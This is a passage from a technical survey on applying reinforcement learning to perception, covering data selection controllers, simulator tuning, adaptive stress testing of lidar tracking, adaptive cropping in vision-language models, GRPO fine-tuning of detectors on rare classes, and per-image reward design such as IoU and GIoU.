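None of these experiments measured rare classes, and the reward can hurt performance on them. If the validation set contains no wheelchair users, training on wheelchair images is unlikely to lower the validation loss. The controller then gets no reward for keeping those images and may learn to leave them out.

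### Choosing what to label

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled data the annotators should label next. The choice matters most where labelling is slow, as in semantic segmentation, where every pixel needs a class. A street image from the Cityscapes dataset took more than an hour and a half to annotate and check.

Casanova, Pinheiro and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced active learning for image segmentation*, cut each Cityscapes image into 128 square regions and used deep Q-learning to train a controller to choose which regions to label. They described the current segmentation model to the controller by running the model on ten representative images and recording its predicted classes and its uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is large when the model divides its probability among several classes. For each candidate region, the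 controller also received a comparison between the region's predicted classes and those in the regions already labelled, which can show, for instance, that the labelled set contains few bicycles.

At each step the controller chose 256 regions, each from its own random pool of 100. The segmentation model trained on them, and the change in its mean IoU on 200 held-out images was the reward. Like mAP, mean IoU gives each of the 19 classes the same weight, so a one-point gain in IoU on motorcycles raises the reward as much as a one-point gain on road surface.

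Casanova and colleagues compared the controller with random selection and with a simple rule that picks the regions with the highest total entropy. These are some of the IoU values, in percent, after 12,000 regions, averaged over five runs:

| Class | Random | Highest entropy | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 96.7 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Fence | 36.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Truck | 27.0 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
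| Train | 23.3 | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Rider | 31.8 | 40.9 | 45.2 |
| Motorcycle | 33.0 | 43.2 | 45.1 |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 58.8 | 62.3 | 63.3 |

The controller beats random selection by 4.5 points, while the entropy rule, which needs no training, beats it by 3.5. The controller's clearest advantage is on riders. On trains it leads the entropy rule by 2.3 points, but the entropy rule's results on trains had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs.

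Further tests indicate that the controller's advantage depends on receiving more than the highest entropy values and on choosing regions rather than whole images. With a budget of 4,000 regions, a controller that received only the highest entropy values scored 57.3%, slightly below the entropy rule's 57.6%. Adding the average and minimum entropy raised this to 58.1%, and adding the comparison with the regions already labelled raised it to 58.9%. On the smaller dataset CamVid, the controller did no better than random selection when choosing whole images. Most street images contain plenty of road and sky, so labelling an entire image for one bicycle wastes most of the effort.

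The controller reached 96% of the fully supervised performance with 20,000 regions. The entropy rule needed about 6,000 more, equivalent to about 45 fully labelled images. However, the experiment also used 360 fully labelled images to train the controller, describe the model and compute the reward, while the 20,000 selected regions amount to only about 156 images. Casanova and colleagues also used this initial set to pretrain and tune the models they compared, so all the methods benefited from it. A team without such a set would have to label one before it could train the controller, and for a single project the entropy rule would probably require less labelling.

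### Setting a simulator

If the archive holds no suitable images, a simulator can produce them with exact labels, but someone still has to set its parameters, such as how often each type of car appears. *Learning To Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018) trains a controller to choose these parameters. The controller draws them from a normal distribution, the simulator renders a training set, and a segmentation model trains on that set. The reward is the model's IoU for cars on real validation images, and REINFORCE shifts the mean of the distribution towards parameters with high rewards.

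On KITTI, a model trained on images from the learned settings had an IoU of 0.579 for cars, compared with 0.480 for random settings. Training on 982 real images did much better, at 0.778. The experiment measured only cars, a common class. Ruiz and colleagues argue that the method could also produce more of the unusual situations that real datasets lack, but they did not test this.

A small experiment with artificial data tested how well such a controller can compensate for a limited simulator. The "real" data had two classes, each with three clusters of points. When the simulator could generate only two clusters per class, the controller found settings that gave 99.6% accuracy, slightly above the 99.5% from training on the true distribution. Simulated data can therefore be useful without closely resembling real data. When the simulator could generate only one cluster per class, accuracy was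 67.0%. By the same logic, if a simulator cannot render wheelchairs, changing its weather or traffic settings will not teach a model about wheelchair users.

Reinforcement learning may also be needlessly complicated for finding a few settings. Ruiz and colleagues reported an IoU of only 0.407 for random search, which tries random settings and keeps the best. In *AutoSimulate* (2020), however, standard random search and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores to pick the next settings, both outperformed the REINFORCE method. *AutoSimulate* used its own version of the REINFORCE method because Ruiz and colleagues had not published their code. Designers can try both random search and Bayesian optimisation with existing software before they build a controller.

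A controller has more to learn when the best simulator settings differ between tasks. *Task2Sim* (2021) trained a controller on a set of tasks to choose the settings for each one. The reward was a model's accuracy on the task after pre-training on the simulated images.

### When the validation set is small

The controllers described so far learn from a score on held-out data, which is noisy for rare classes. If the validation set contains 15 wheelchair users, one changed prediction moves the recall for that class by 1/15, or 6.7 points. When the reward is a mean over 19 classes, this changes it by 0.35 points. A controller rewarded for the difference between two successive scores, as in the active learning experiment, can easily receive more reward for a lucky prediction than for a useful choice of data.

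Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose that a controller tries 20 selections of training data and that all of the resulting models are equally good, with a 60% chance of recognising any new wheelchair user. A given model gets at least 12 of the 15 validation examples right, a recall of 80% or more, with a probability of about 0.09. If the models' errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

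1 − (1 − 0.09)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

The controller would then favour a selection that appears to have raised recall by 20 points but has changed nothing. The real probability is lower because models tested on the same images tend to make similar errors, but a controller may make hundreds of attempts. Ruiz and colleagues used 600 rounds on KITTI.

Using overall accuracy as the reward reduces the noise, but the rare class then barely affects the reward. In a validation set of 1,000 images, recognising all 15 wheelchair users instead of none raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

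Yoon and colleagues tested how small the validation set can be. Their controller found mislabelled training examples reasonably well with 100 to 400 validation examples, and with as few as 10 on a table of census data. This is weak evidence about rare classes, because they had changed 20% of the labels at random. The errors were spread over the whole dataset, so every validation example helped to detect them. In contrast, only the 15 wheelchair images can be used to test whether a choice of data helps with wheelchair users.

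Some of the noise in the reward comes from counting right and wrong answers. If the model's probability for the correct one of two classes rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on one of 15 examples, recall jumps by 6.7 points, while the average logarithmic loss falls by only 0.003. A reward based on the loss therefore changes less in response to small shifts near the decision boundary. Another part of the noise can be removed by training the perception model several times with different random seeds and averaging the rewards, but this takes several times as much computation.

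Neither measure makes 15 people representative of all wheelchair users. Designers can move more rare examples into the validation set, but that leaves fewer for training. They also need a separate test set that never influences the controller, with enough rare examples for a reasonably narrow confidence interval. Ruiz et al. and Casanova et al. both reported final results on images that had not contributed to the reward.

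### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing rewards a controller for making another system fail, in order to find weaknesses before the system encounters them in use. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a tester can almost always find some failure. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. They therefore search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers.

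Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted the method to perception. They tested a system that detects vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The system then tracks the vehicles and predicts their paths. The controller adds a disturbance to the point cloud at each time step, and its reward is

- ln p(a) for a disturbance a that has not yet led to a failure, where p(a) is the probability of that disturbance;
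- 0 when the system fails;
- −α, a large penalty, if the recording ends without a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total goes to the most probable sequence that causes a failure.

In a simple version of the test, each lidar point on one chosen vehicle disappears with a probability of 0.1. If the vehicle has 50 points, the log-probability of losing a particular set of 15 is 15 ln 0.1 + 35 ln 0.9 ≈ −38, and that of losing none is 50 ln 0.9 ≈ −5. Removing a particular set of 15 points in each of four steps therefore has a total log-probability of about −153. Removing none in the first three steps and 15 in the last is more likely, with a total of about −54. The search by Delecki and colleagues found a failure of this second kind, in which it removed no points at first and then 15 from the front of the vehicle. The detector's estimate of the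 vehicle's heading flipped by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way.

The main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes with simulated rain added. A failure meant losing a vehicle's track, misplacing the vehicle by more than 2 metres, or missing its final position by more than 15 metres in each of the five most confident predictions. The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, it had a failure rate of 51.2%, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. In lighter rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, the rates were 31.7% and 22.1%. An attack that uses the detector's internal features to find the points that matter most to the detector had a higher failure rate, 69.1%, but it does not search for likely sequences.

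The fixed penalty α is the same for a harmless disturbance and a near failure. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard reward instead subtracts the distance by which the simulation missed a failure, so the penalty shrinks as the search gets closer to one. The search algorithm also matters. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

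Because Delecki and colleagues added the rain to recorded scenes, the original boxes are still valid ground truth. Engineers could therefore train on the failures if they test the new model on other scenes. The probabilities depend on the accuracy of the rain model, so a failure that is likely in simulation may be uncommon on the road. Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the search that looks for cases where only one of two systems fails. After further training, engineers could use it to find inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one does not.

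### Cropping and zooming

A perception model can also fail because it receives too few pixels of a small object. Vision-language models convert an image into visual tokens, each a list of numbers describing a small patch, and more tokens require more computation. Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model, converts an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels into 2,678 tokens. Reducing the image to a quarter of its pixels avoids most of this computation but shrinks a pedestrian from 12 pixels wide to 6.

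In 2025, several research groups trained models to request more detail when they need it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Synergy*, call this dynamic perception, in which a model can return to an image several times for more information. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 let a model zoom and crop to answer detailed questions more accurately. Pixel Reasoner used a curiosity reward to encourage the model to work with the image while it reasons. VisionThink starts with a small version of the image and can request the full-resolution one.

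Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptVision*, let the model request only part of the full-resolution image. It first receives a question and an image at a quarter of the original resolution. It can answer at once, or give the coordinates of a box, receive that region in full detail and then answer. Its reward has several terms:

- 1 for a correct answer, which another language model checks, and 0.5 for the required format;
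- −0.1 for a correct answer that used a crop, to discourage unnecessary crops;
- −0.1 for a correct answer without a crop, if fewer than a fifth of the correct answers in the group came without one, since such an answer was probably a lucky guess;
- 1 for a crop that contains the subject of the question, as judged by GPT-4o, minus a penalty for a large crop.

The size penalty compares the size of each useful crop with the average for useful crops in its group. If three such crops cover 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, the average is 20%, and the largest crop is 50% larger than average. Its penalty is twice this excess, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which cancels its whole reward for being useful. If all the crops cover the entire image, none exceeds the average, so none is penalized.

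Lin, Liu and colleagues also tested the model with individual reward terms removed. Without the two small deductions of 0.1, the model soon requested crops far too often. Without the reward for useful crops, it stopped requesting them after only 10 training steps and answered every question from the small image.

Even with all the terms in place, ordinary GRPO gave poor results. The share of answers with a crop first fell almost to zero, then rose sharply after about 20 steps, and the finished model cropped every image. Lin, Liu and colleagues blame the fact that GRPO gives the crop request and the final answer the same advantage, and that it gives the request too little weight. The sizes of the rewards probably contributed too. Suppose that a question is easy enough for all 16 answers in a group to be correct, and that eight of them used a useful crop of the same size. If a direct answer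 gets no tool reward, the calculation is:

| | Direct answer | Crop, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer, with deductions | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reward for the crop | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Advantage from the total, as in GRPO | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage of the answer + 0.3 × advantage of the crop | +0.7 | −0.7 |

GRPO makes the crop more likely even though the question did not require one. The last row shows how *AdaptVision* corrects this with Decoupled Turn Policy Optimization, which computes a separate advantage for each kind of reward and gives the crop advantage a weight of 0.3. The small deduction for an unnecessary crop is then enough to make the crop less likely. If the direct answers had been wrong, both advantages would have favoured the crop. The method also averages the training signal separately for crop requests and answers, so that the longer answers do not outweigh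 the requests.

Lin, Liu and colleagues tested the models on nine sets of questions about charts, documents, mathematical figures and photographs. The averages below are relative to the original model with full-resolution images:

| Model | Visual tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 100% | 100% |
| Quarter resolution, no crops | 25% | 92.1% |
| VisionThink, as released | 99% | 98.4% |
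| VisionThink, retrained for the comparison | 52% | 95.8% |
| AdaptVision with ordinary GRPO | 57% | 96.7% |
| AdaptVision | 33% | 97.9% |

Crops helped most when the answer depended on small print. On questions about charts, the score was 62.9 with the small image alone, 75.9 with crops, and 79.8 at full resolution. But on three of the nine sets, the cropping model did slightly worse than the original model did with only the small image. One of these was RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs, where the cropping model scored 67.3 and the original model scored 68.8.

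The results do not carry over directly to finding rare road users. A question such as "What number is on the bus?" specifies what to search for, but a detector has to find objects that nobody has mentioned. If a distant wheelchair user is not visible in the small image, the policy has no cue to crop there. A crop also cannot show what is behind a parked van. To see hidden objects, the system needs another camera position or a later video frame, and a policy could learn to request those only if they are among its actions.

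## Fine-tuning a perception model on a task reward

Reinforcement learning can also change the perception model, by rewarding the boxes, masks or labels it produces. The method suits models that generate their output as a sequence of tokens, because they can produce several answers for one image and training can favour the better ones. In most published comparisons, it has improved detection more than supervised training on the same images. There is much less evidence on rare classes, and the most direct test covers six categories with at most ten training images each.

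### The training procedure

Training has five steps:

1. Train the model on labels until it gives reasonable outputs. Pinto and colleagues trained their detector for 400,000 steps on Objects365, a large detection dataset, and for another 10,000 on COCO.
2. Take a batch of images and sample at least two complete outputs for each. Researchers who use GRPO often sample eight.
3. Compute the reward of every output.
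4. Turn the rewards into advantages and make a small update. Pinto and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of their rate for supervised training on COCO.
5. At regular intervals, measure the reward and the real evaluation metric on held-out images. If the reward rises while the metric falls, stop and revise the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat with new batches. Once trained, the model picks the most probable symbol at each position instead of sampling. Sampling slows training because the model has to generate an output one symbol at a time, whereas it can compute the probability of a known annotation in a single pass.

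The fifth step is necessary because the reward scores one image at a time, while mAP depends on the ranking of boxes across the whole test set. In Pinto and colleagues' detection experiment, the reward and mAP rose together. mAP rose from 39.2 to 52.3 in the first 20,000 steps, but reached only 53.2 after 60,000.

Designers should also track abilities that the reward does not cover. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a segmentation model that first outputs whether the requested object is in the image and then lists every instance. They used only images that contained the object. On a separate benchmark, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 67.0 to 73.3. But the model learned to output "found" almost regardless of the image, and its score for telling present from absent objects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, dropped from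 0.60 to 0.39. When they left the present-or-absent output out of the training update, that score was 0.62.

Long outputs may need a further adjustment. Standard GRPO averages the update over the length of each output, so at the same advantage, each symbol in a list of 20 objects has about ten times as much influence as each symbol in a list of 200. This favours short lists. Chaybouti and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead of the output's length. This raised the F1 score from 61.2 to 69.8 on images with more than 300 objects, but the standard version did better on images with 50 to 300.

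### Why supervised training comes first

Pinto and colleagues doubted that a detector with random weights could learn from rewards alone, and a rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image contains one pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Of the 10¹² boxes that a random model might draw, at most about 21 million have an IoU of 0.5 or more with the pedestrian, fewer than one in 47,000. If the model must also guess the right class out of COCO's 80, the chance falls below one in 3.7 million. Nearly every pair of samples would receive no reward and leave the model unchanged.

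After supervised training, most samples lie near real objects but differ in quality, so their rewards differ too. However, supervised training does not directly optimize box quality. If the annotated left edge is at position 300, the usual loss treats probability on positions 301 and 900 the same, while IoU would give position 301 almost full credit. The model also learns to continue lists written by annotators. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier boxes, including any mistakes, and may list the same object repeatedly or stop too soon.

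### From detection to captions

Before 2023, researchers had used REINFORCE to improve image captions and to choose among a detector's candidate boxes. Pinto and colleagues were apparently the first to show that the same simple method works for general-purpose vision models on several tasks. One of these was panoptic segmentation, in which the model gives every pixel a class and separates individual objects. Its usual score is panoptic quality, which is calculated for each class as

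sum of the IoUs of matched regions / (matches + ½ false regions + ½ missed regions)

and then averaged. With three matches at an IoU of 0.8, one false region and one missed region, the quality is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6.

| Task | Score | After supervised training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Object detection | Average recall | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
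| Captioning | CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 120.0 | 134.5 |

The gain of 15 points in mAP partly reflects a weak starting point. The supervised detector returned few boxes, and its confidences were of little use for ranking them. During reward training, an additional supervised loss taught it to predict the IoU of its own boxes, and these predictions then served as confidences. The tuned detector scored about 7 points higher than Pix2Seq, an earlier detector of the same kind and size that had reached 47.1 with supervised training and several specialised tricks. In panoptic segmentation, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the 45.8 of a supervised model that received images 2.5 times as wide and as high.

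Comparing each output with a second sample accounted for much of the improvement. After 10,000 steps, panoptic quality was 44.6 without comparison, 46.0 with one other sample and 46.2 with seven. Caption scores were 124.2, 132.9 and 134.3 respectively. One other sample therefore gives most of the benefit of comparison, at least when the supervised model is already strong.

To examine where the better outputs came from, Pinto and colleagues also drew 10,000 captions per image from the supervised model and 10,000 from the tuned one. More than half of the tuned model's captions had a reward above 125, compared with fewer than 5% of the supervised model's. But the supervised model's best captions were excellent, and a pool of more than 100 samples usually contained some of them. Choosing the most probable caption missed them, even among 10,000 samples. Reward training therefore seems mainly to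 have raised the probability of good captions that the supervised model could already write, but rarely did. The analysis covered only captions. If the same holds for boxes, the method will help more with objects the model sometimes finds than with those it never finds.

The COCO results are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether the least common classes improved.

### Six rare categories

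The pre-training data of vision-language models includes many objects that detection datasets barely contain. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GRPO with a few labelled images is enough to make use of this. The experiments started from the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. Given an image and a category, the model had to write down its reasoning and then list a box and a confidence for every object of that category. The reward combined box overlap, the quality of the confidences and correct formatting, and the training objective included a KL penalty.

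For the test on rare classes, Liu and colleagues chose six categories from LVIS. They trained each model for 200 steps, once on the annotated answers and once with the reward. The figures are average precision in percent:

| Category | 2B: start | Supervised | Reward | 7B: start | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 2.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| Die | 1.2 | 7.6 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 27.8 |
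| Kitchen table | 13.4 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 49.7 | 70.6 |
| Omelet | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 29.2 | 23.5 |
| Papaya | 1.5 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| Stepladder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 29.3 |
| mAP as published | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 33.8 |

With the smaller model, reinforcement learning scored higher in all six categories and reached nearly twice the mAP of supervised fine-tuning. With the larger model, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on buggies, omelets and papayas, and reinforcement learning scored higher on the other three. Reinforcement learning's overall lead came mostly from kitchen tables and stepladders. Without those two categories, supervised fine-tuning was about one point better. The published mean of 33.8 does not quite match the six values, which average 33.1.

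Liu and colleagues call this a 10-shot experiment, but its six categories had between one and ten training images each, so the training set contained at most 60 images. These are only six of the 337 categories that LVIS counts as rare. If a category has only five objects in the test set, detecting one more of them can change its average precision by around 20 points, as much as the largest differences between the two methods. The results for the 7B model are therefore too few to show which method is better for rare categories.

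*Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an extended version from the same group, reports the same values for the six categories. It adds tests of the reward settings but does not repeat the rare-class experiment.

Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on common classes with few training images. The 2B model scored 19.6 mAP on eight COCO categories before fine-tuning. With one image per category, supervised fine-tuning left it at 19.5 and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.6. With eight images per category, supervised fine-tuning raised it to 30.2, which is still below the one-image result for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with eight images raised it to 47.4.

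Much of this improvement probably comes from better use of what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained on 48 common COCO categories and tested on 17 others absent from the fine-tuning data. On these unseen categories, the 2B model scored 9.6 before fine-tuning, 16.7 with supervised fine-tuning and 27.9 with reinforcement learning. The 7B model scored 25.0, 26.9 and 32.3. On 13 rare LVIS categories, also absent from the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning raised the 2B model's score from 2.7 to 20.7. The model cannot have learned what these objects look like from images of other objects, but it can have learned to list boxes properly. This skill may also explain part of the gain on the six rare categories.

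Reinforcement learning also outperformed supervised fine-tuning in classification. With one training image per class from four datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, supervised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 56.0% to 51.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 80.3%. On cars, accuracy started at 56.8% and fell to 30.0% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 93.8% with reinforcement learning. A model can hardly learn to recognise nearly all the cars from one photograph of each, so it must already have had the knowledge to recognise most of them. Designers can check for such hidden knowledge before training by sampling several answers for each rare input and counting how often at least one is correct.

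Training a model to locate objects may also help it classify them. *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (2026) tested how well a model classified diseases after being trained only to draw boxes in medical images. Without fine-tuning, the model correctly classified only 20.6% of the skin lesion images in HAM10000. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the classification task both raised this accuracy. When the model was trained with GRPO on boxes alone, its classification improved as the number of training images grew.

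### Tasks where the reward helped most

Few-shot experiments put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because a model can easily memorise a handful of answers. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead used 5,000 to 10,000 examples per task. It trained the 2B version of Qwen2-VL to locate a described object, read pages of text and count objects, and the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL to detect objects. It sampled eight outputs for each input and used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. For counting and detection, the program paired predicted objects with real ones before computing the reward.

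| Task | Start | Supervised | Reward | Supervised, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| The same, without position words (RefCOCO+) | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Reading pages (F1) | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| Counting, test set | 50.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Detection on COCO (mAP) | 16.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning in every comparison, by about one point in locating a single object, 6 points in detection and almost 16 in counting. On the counting validation set, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.2 to 58.0, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.1. A round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped only in reading.

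Yu and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call perceptual perplexity. Tasks with several objects and classes have many possible outputs, so the model has more to gain from trying different ones. They write that reinforcement learning did worse than the alternatives on simpler tasks such as locating objects and reading, but their figures support this only for reading. Reinforcement learning alone gave the best results in locating objects, though by a small margin. Every starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning before the experiment, so the results for the extra supervised round do not support starting without any supervised fine-tuning.

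### Written reasoning

Many vision-language models trained with GRPO write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice adopted from models that solve math problems. Liu and colleagues attribute much of their models' improvement to this reasoning. In their published examples, however, the models trained with reinforcement learning reason before answering, while the supervised models answer immediately. Because the models differ in both training method and answer format, comparing them cannot show how much the reasoning contributed.

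Yu and colleagues tested the reasoning separately. They trained and ran otherwise similar models with and without it:

| Task | Start | Reward, with reasoning | Reward, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| Reading pages (F1) | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting, test set | 50.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Detection on COCO (mAP) | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

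The detection figures come from a smaller run than the one that produced the 31.9 in the previous table. Written reasoning lowered the score on all four tasks, and it left the model worse at locating objects and reading text than it was before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on visual patterns that sentences do not capture. Finding a bounding box usually takes one step, so there is little to work out in words.

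Reasoning could still be useful when the request does not name its target. Liu and colleagues also used questions such as which item a swimmer needs to see clearly underwater, where the model has to think of goggles before it can find them. With 239 training images, the IoU of the 2B model rose from 26.9 to 28.3 with supervised fine-tuning and to 37.6 with reinforcement learning. The IoU of the 7B model fell from 40.4 to 39.1 with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 43.9 with reinforcement learning. This experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning either. A request to find all wheelchair users names its target directly, so a designer should begin without written reasoning and add it only if a test on the same data shows a benefit.

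### Better data or a better training signal

A team that applies reinforcement learning often collects new training images for it, and the new images might explain the improvement. Chaybouti and colleagues checked this with their segmentation model, which has 600 million parameters. They collected about 2,500 very crowded images, corrected by human annotators, and 11,000 difficult descriptions of objects. They then trained one copy of the model on the annotations and another with GRPO, using a reward that deducts points for missed and false objects. The crowded test images contain up to 500 objects each:

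| Training | F1 on crowded images | Mean F1 on all six test sets | Masks per crowded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.9 | 56.7 | 182 |
| Supervised, new data | 77.3 | 57.4 | 248 |
| GRPO, new data | 80.5 | 59.4 | 156 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, new data | 80.9 | 58.8 | 165 |

On crowded images, supervised training on the new data added 5.4 points, and training on the reward with GRPO added another 3.2. The supervised model found more objects but also produced more duplicate masks. GRPO removed nearly all the duplicates, because each one counted as a false object and lowered the reward. The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, since supervised training made only one pass over the new data, while GRPO, at 64 images a step for 600 steps, would have made nearly three.

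The researchers repeated the experiment with a small detector modelled on Pix2Seq. After supervised training, it never ended its list of boxes and often repeated boxes. Designers usually remove such repeats with non-maximum suppression, a rule that deletes boxes that overlap too much with a more confident one. With this rule in place, 500 steps of reinforcement learning raised the F1 score from 25.2 to 59.8 on COCO and from 44.3 to 60.8 on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs. After reinforcement learning, the rule made almost no difference. This independently supports Pinto and colleagues' main result, although the starting detector was weak.

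Reinforcement learning improved the large model's F1 score by 21.5 points on images with more than 300 objects of the requested kind, but by only 1.5 points on images with two or fewer. A street image rarely contains more than one or two wheelchair users, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the gain a designer can expect for detecting them.

A simpler way to use a reward is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The designer samples several outputs, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as if they were annotations. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this method with GRPO on an artificial family of tasks, not shown to involve images, and GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher. Repeating the sampling three times with the improved model closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest may remain because rejection sampling discards the wrong outputs, while GRPO also makes them less likely. A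 similar comparison on rare objects would be valuable, because rejection sampling needs only ordinary supervised training software.

### Comparison with specialised detectors

A vision-language model can improve greatly from its starting point and still not be a good detector. Perception-R1 reached 31.9 mAP on COCO. Of the three older specialised detectors that Yu and colleagues list, it beat YOLOv3 (27.9) but not Faster R-CNN (35.6) or DETR (42.0), despite their claim that it matches or exceeds specialised models. Pinto and colleagues' much smaller detector, trained extensively on detection data, had already reached 54.3 two years earlier.

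For classes without training boxes, *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) introduces VLDet, a specialised detector that accepts class names as text. VLDet reached an average precision of 58.7 on the 17 COCO categories left out of its final training, compared with 32.3 for the 7B model of Liu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because VLDet first trained on Objects365, which has many of the same kinds of object, while Liu and colleagues used ten images for each of 48 categories. VLDet scored 24.8 on the 337 rare LVIS categories, so rare classes remain difficult for specialised detectors too.

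Reinforcement learning may help less with detectors like DETR, which produce all their candidate boxes at once. Their supervised training pairs each real object with exactly one candidate, which already discourages duplicate boxes. Chaybouti and colleagues examined SAM 3, a similar model for segmentation, by treating its choice of candidates as random and checking whether repeated draws contained better results. They concluded that reinforcement learning is unlikely to help SAM 3, but they did not train it with a reward. *GRPO-RM* (2025) adapts GRPO to another kind of model that does not write sequences, using the predicted classes and their probabilities in place of a group of sampled answers. The paper reports higher accuracy than standard fine-tuning, but also longer training and higher memory use.

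On crowded images, Chaybouti and colleagues' tuned model had an F1 score of 80.5, compared with 58.4 for SAM 3. But SAM 3 was much better at judging whether the requested object was in the image, scoring 0.81 to the tuned model's 0.62 on the scale from chance to perfect. This judgement matters a great deal for a rare class. If one street image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, a model that wrongly reports one in 2% of the other images produces about 20 false alarms for every real case.

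## Turning a perception metric into a reward

The usual score for a detector, mAP, measures its results on a whole test set, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output the model samples. Designers therefore replace mAP with a score for a single image. They can define this score in many ways, and two plausible formulas can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders when an image contains both common and rare objects.

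### Why mAP cannot serve as the reward

Computing average precision separately for each image ignores how confidences compare across images. Suppose one image shows a wheelchair user, whom the detector finds with a confidence of 0.5. A second image shows none, but the detector returns a false box there with a confidence of 0.6. Average precision is 1.0 on the first image and undefined on the second, because the second has no object to find. When a benchmark ranks the two boxes together, the false one comes first, and average precision is 0.5. A per-image score therefore needs an explicit penalty for false boxes, including on images where the object is absent.

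Using the real mAP as the reward would take a lot of compute, because scoring one output would require current outputs for every other image. It would also be uninformative, because changing the output for one image in 5,000 would barely change the mAP.

Many vision-language models also return boxes without confidences. To compute mAP for such a model, *Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every box a confidence of 1, as earlier researchers had done. The ranking then carries no information, so the score depends only on which boxes the model returns.

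### Exact match and overlap

The simplest reward is 1 if the output matches the annotation exactly and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues used it for classification. It suits tasks with one short answer, although "stroller" scores 0 when the annotation is "pushchair" unless the scoring program accepts synonyms. Exact match is nearly useless for bounding boxes, because a box that is one pixel off scores the same as one on the wrong side of the street.

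IoU gives partial credit and is the usual reward for a single box. Yu and colleagues chose similar graded scores for other tasks. They scored counting by the distance between predicted and real points, and reading by the number of character changes needed to correct the model's text.

IoU cannot distinguish between boxes that miss the object altogether. Generalised IoU (GIoU), which Sun and colleagues use, subtracts a term for the empty space in the smallest box that encloses both regions:

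GIoU = IoU − (enclosing area − combined area) / enclosing area

The pedestrian's box in the earlier example is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size has an IoU of 0 whether it is 60 or 160 pixels too far to the right. The GIoU is −(10,000 − 8,000) / 10,000 = −0.2 for the nearer box and −(20,000 − 8,000) / 20,000 = −0.6 for the farther one. But Sun and colleagues also keep each part of their reward between 0 and 1, and setting negative values to 0 removes this difference.

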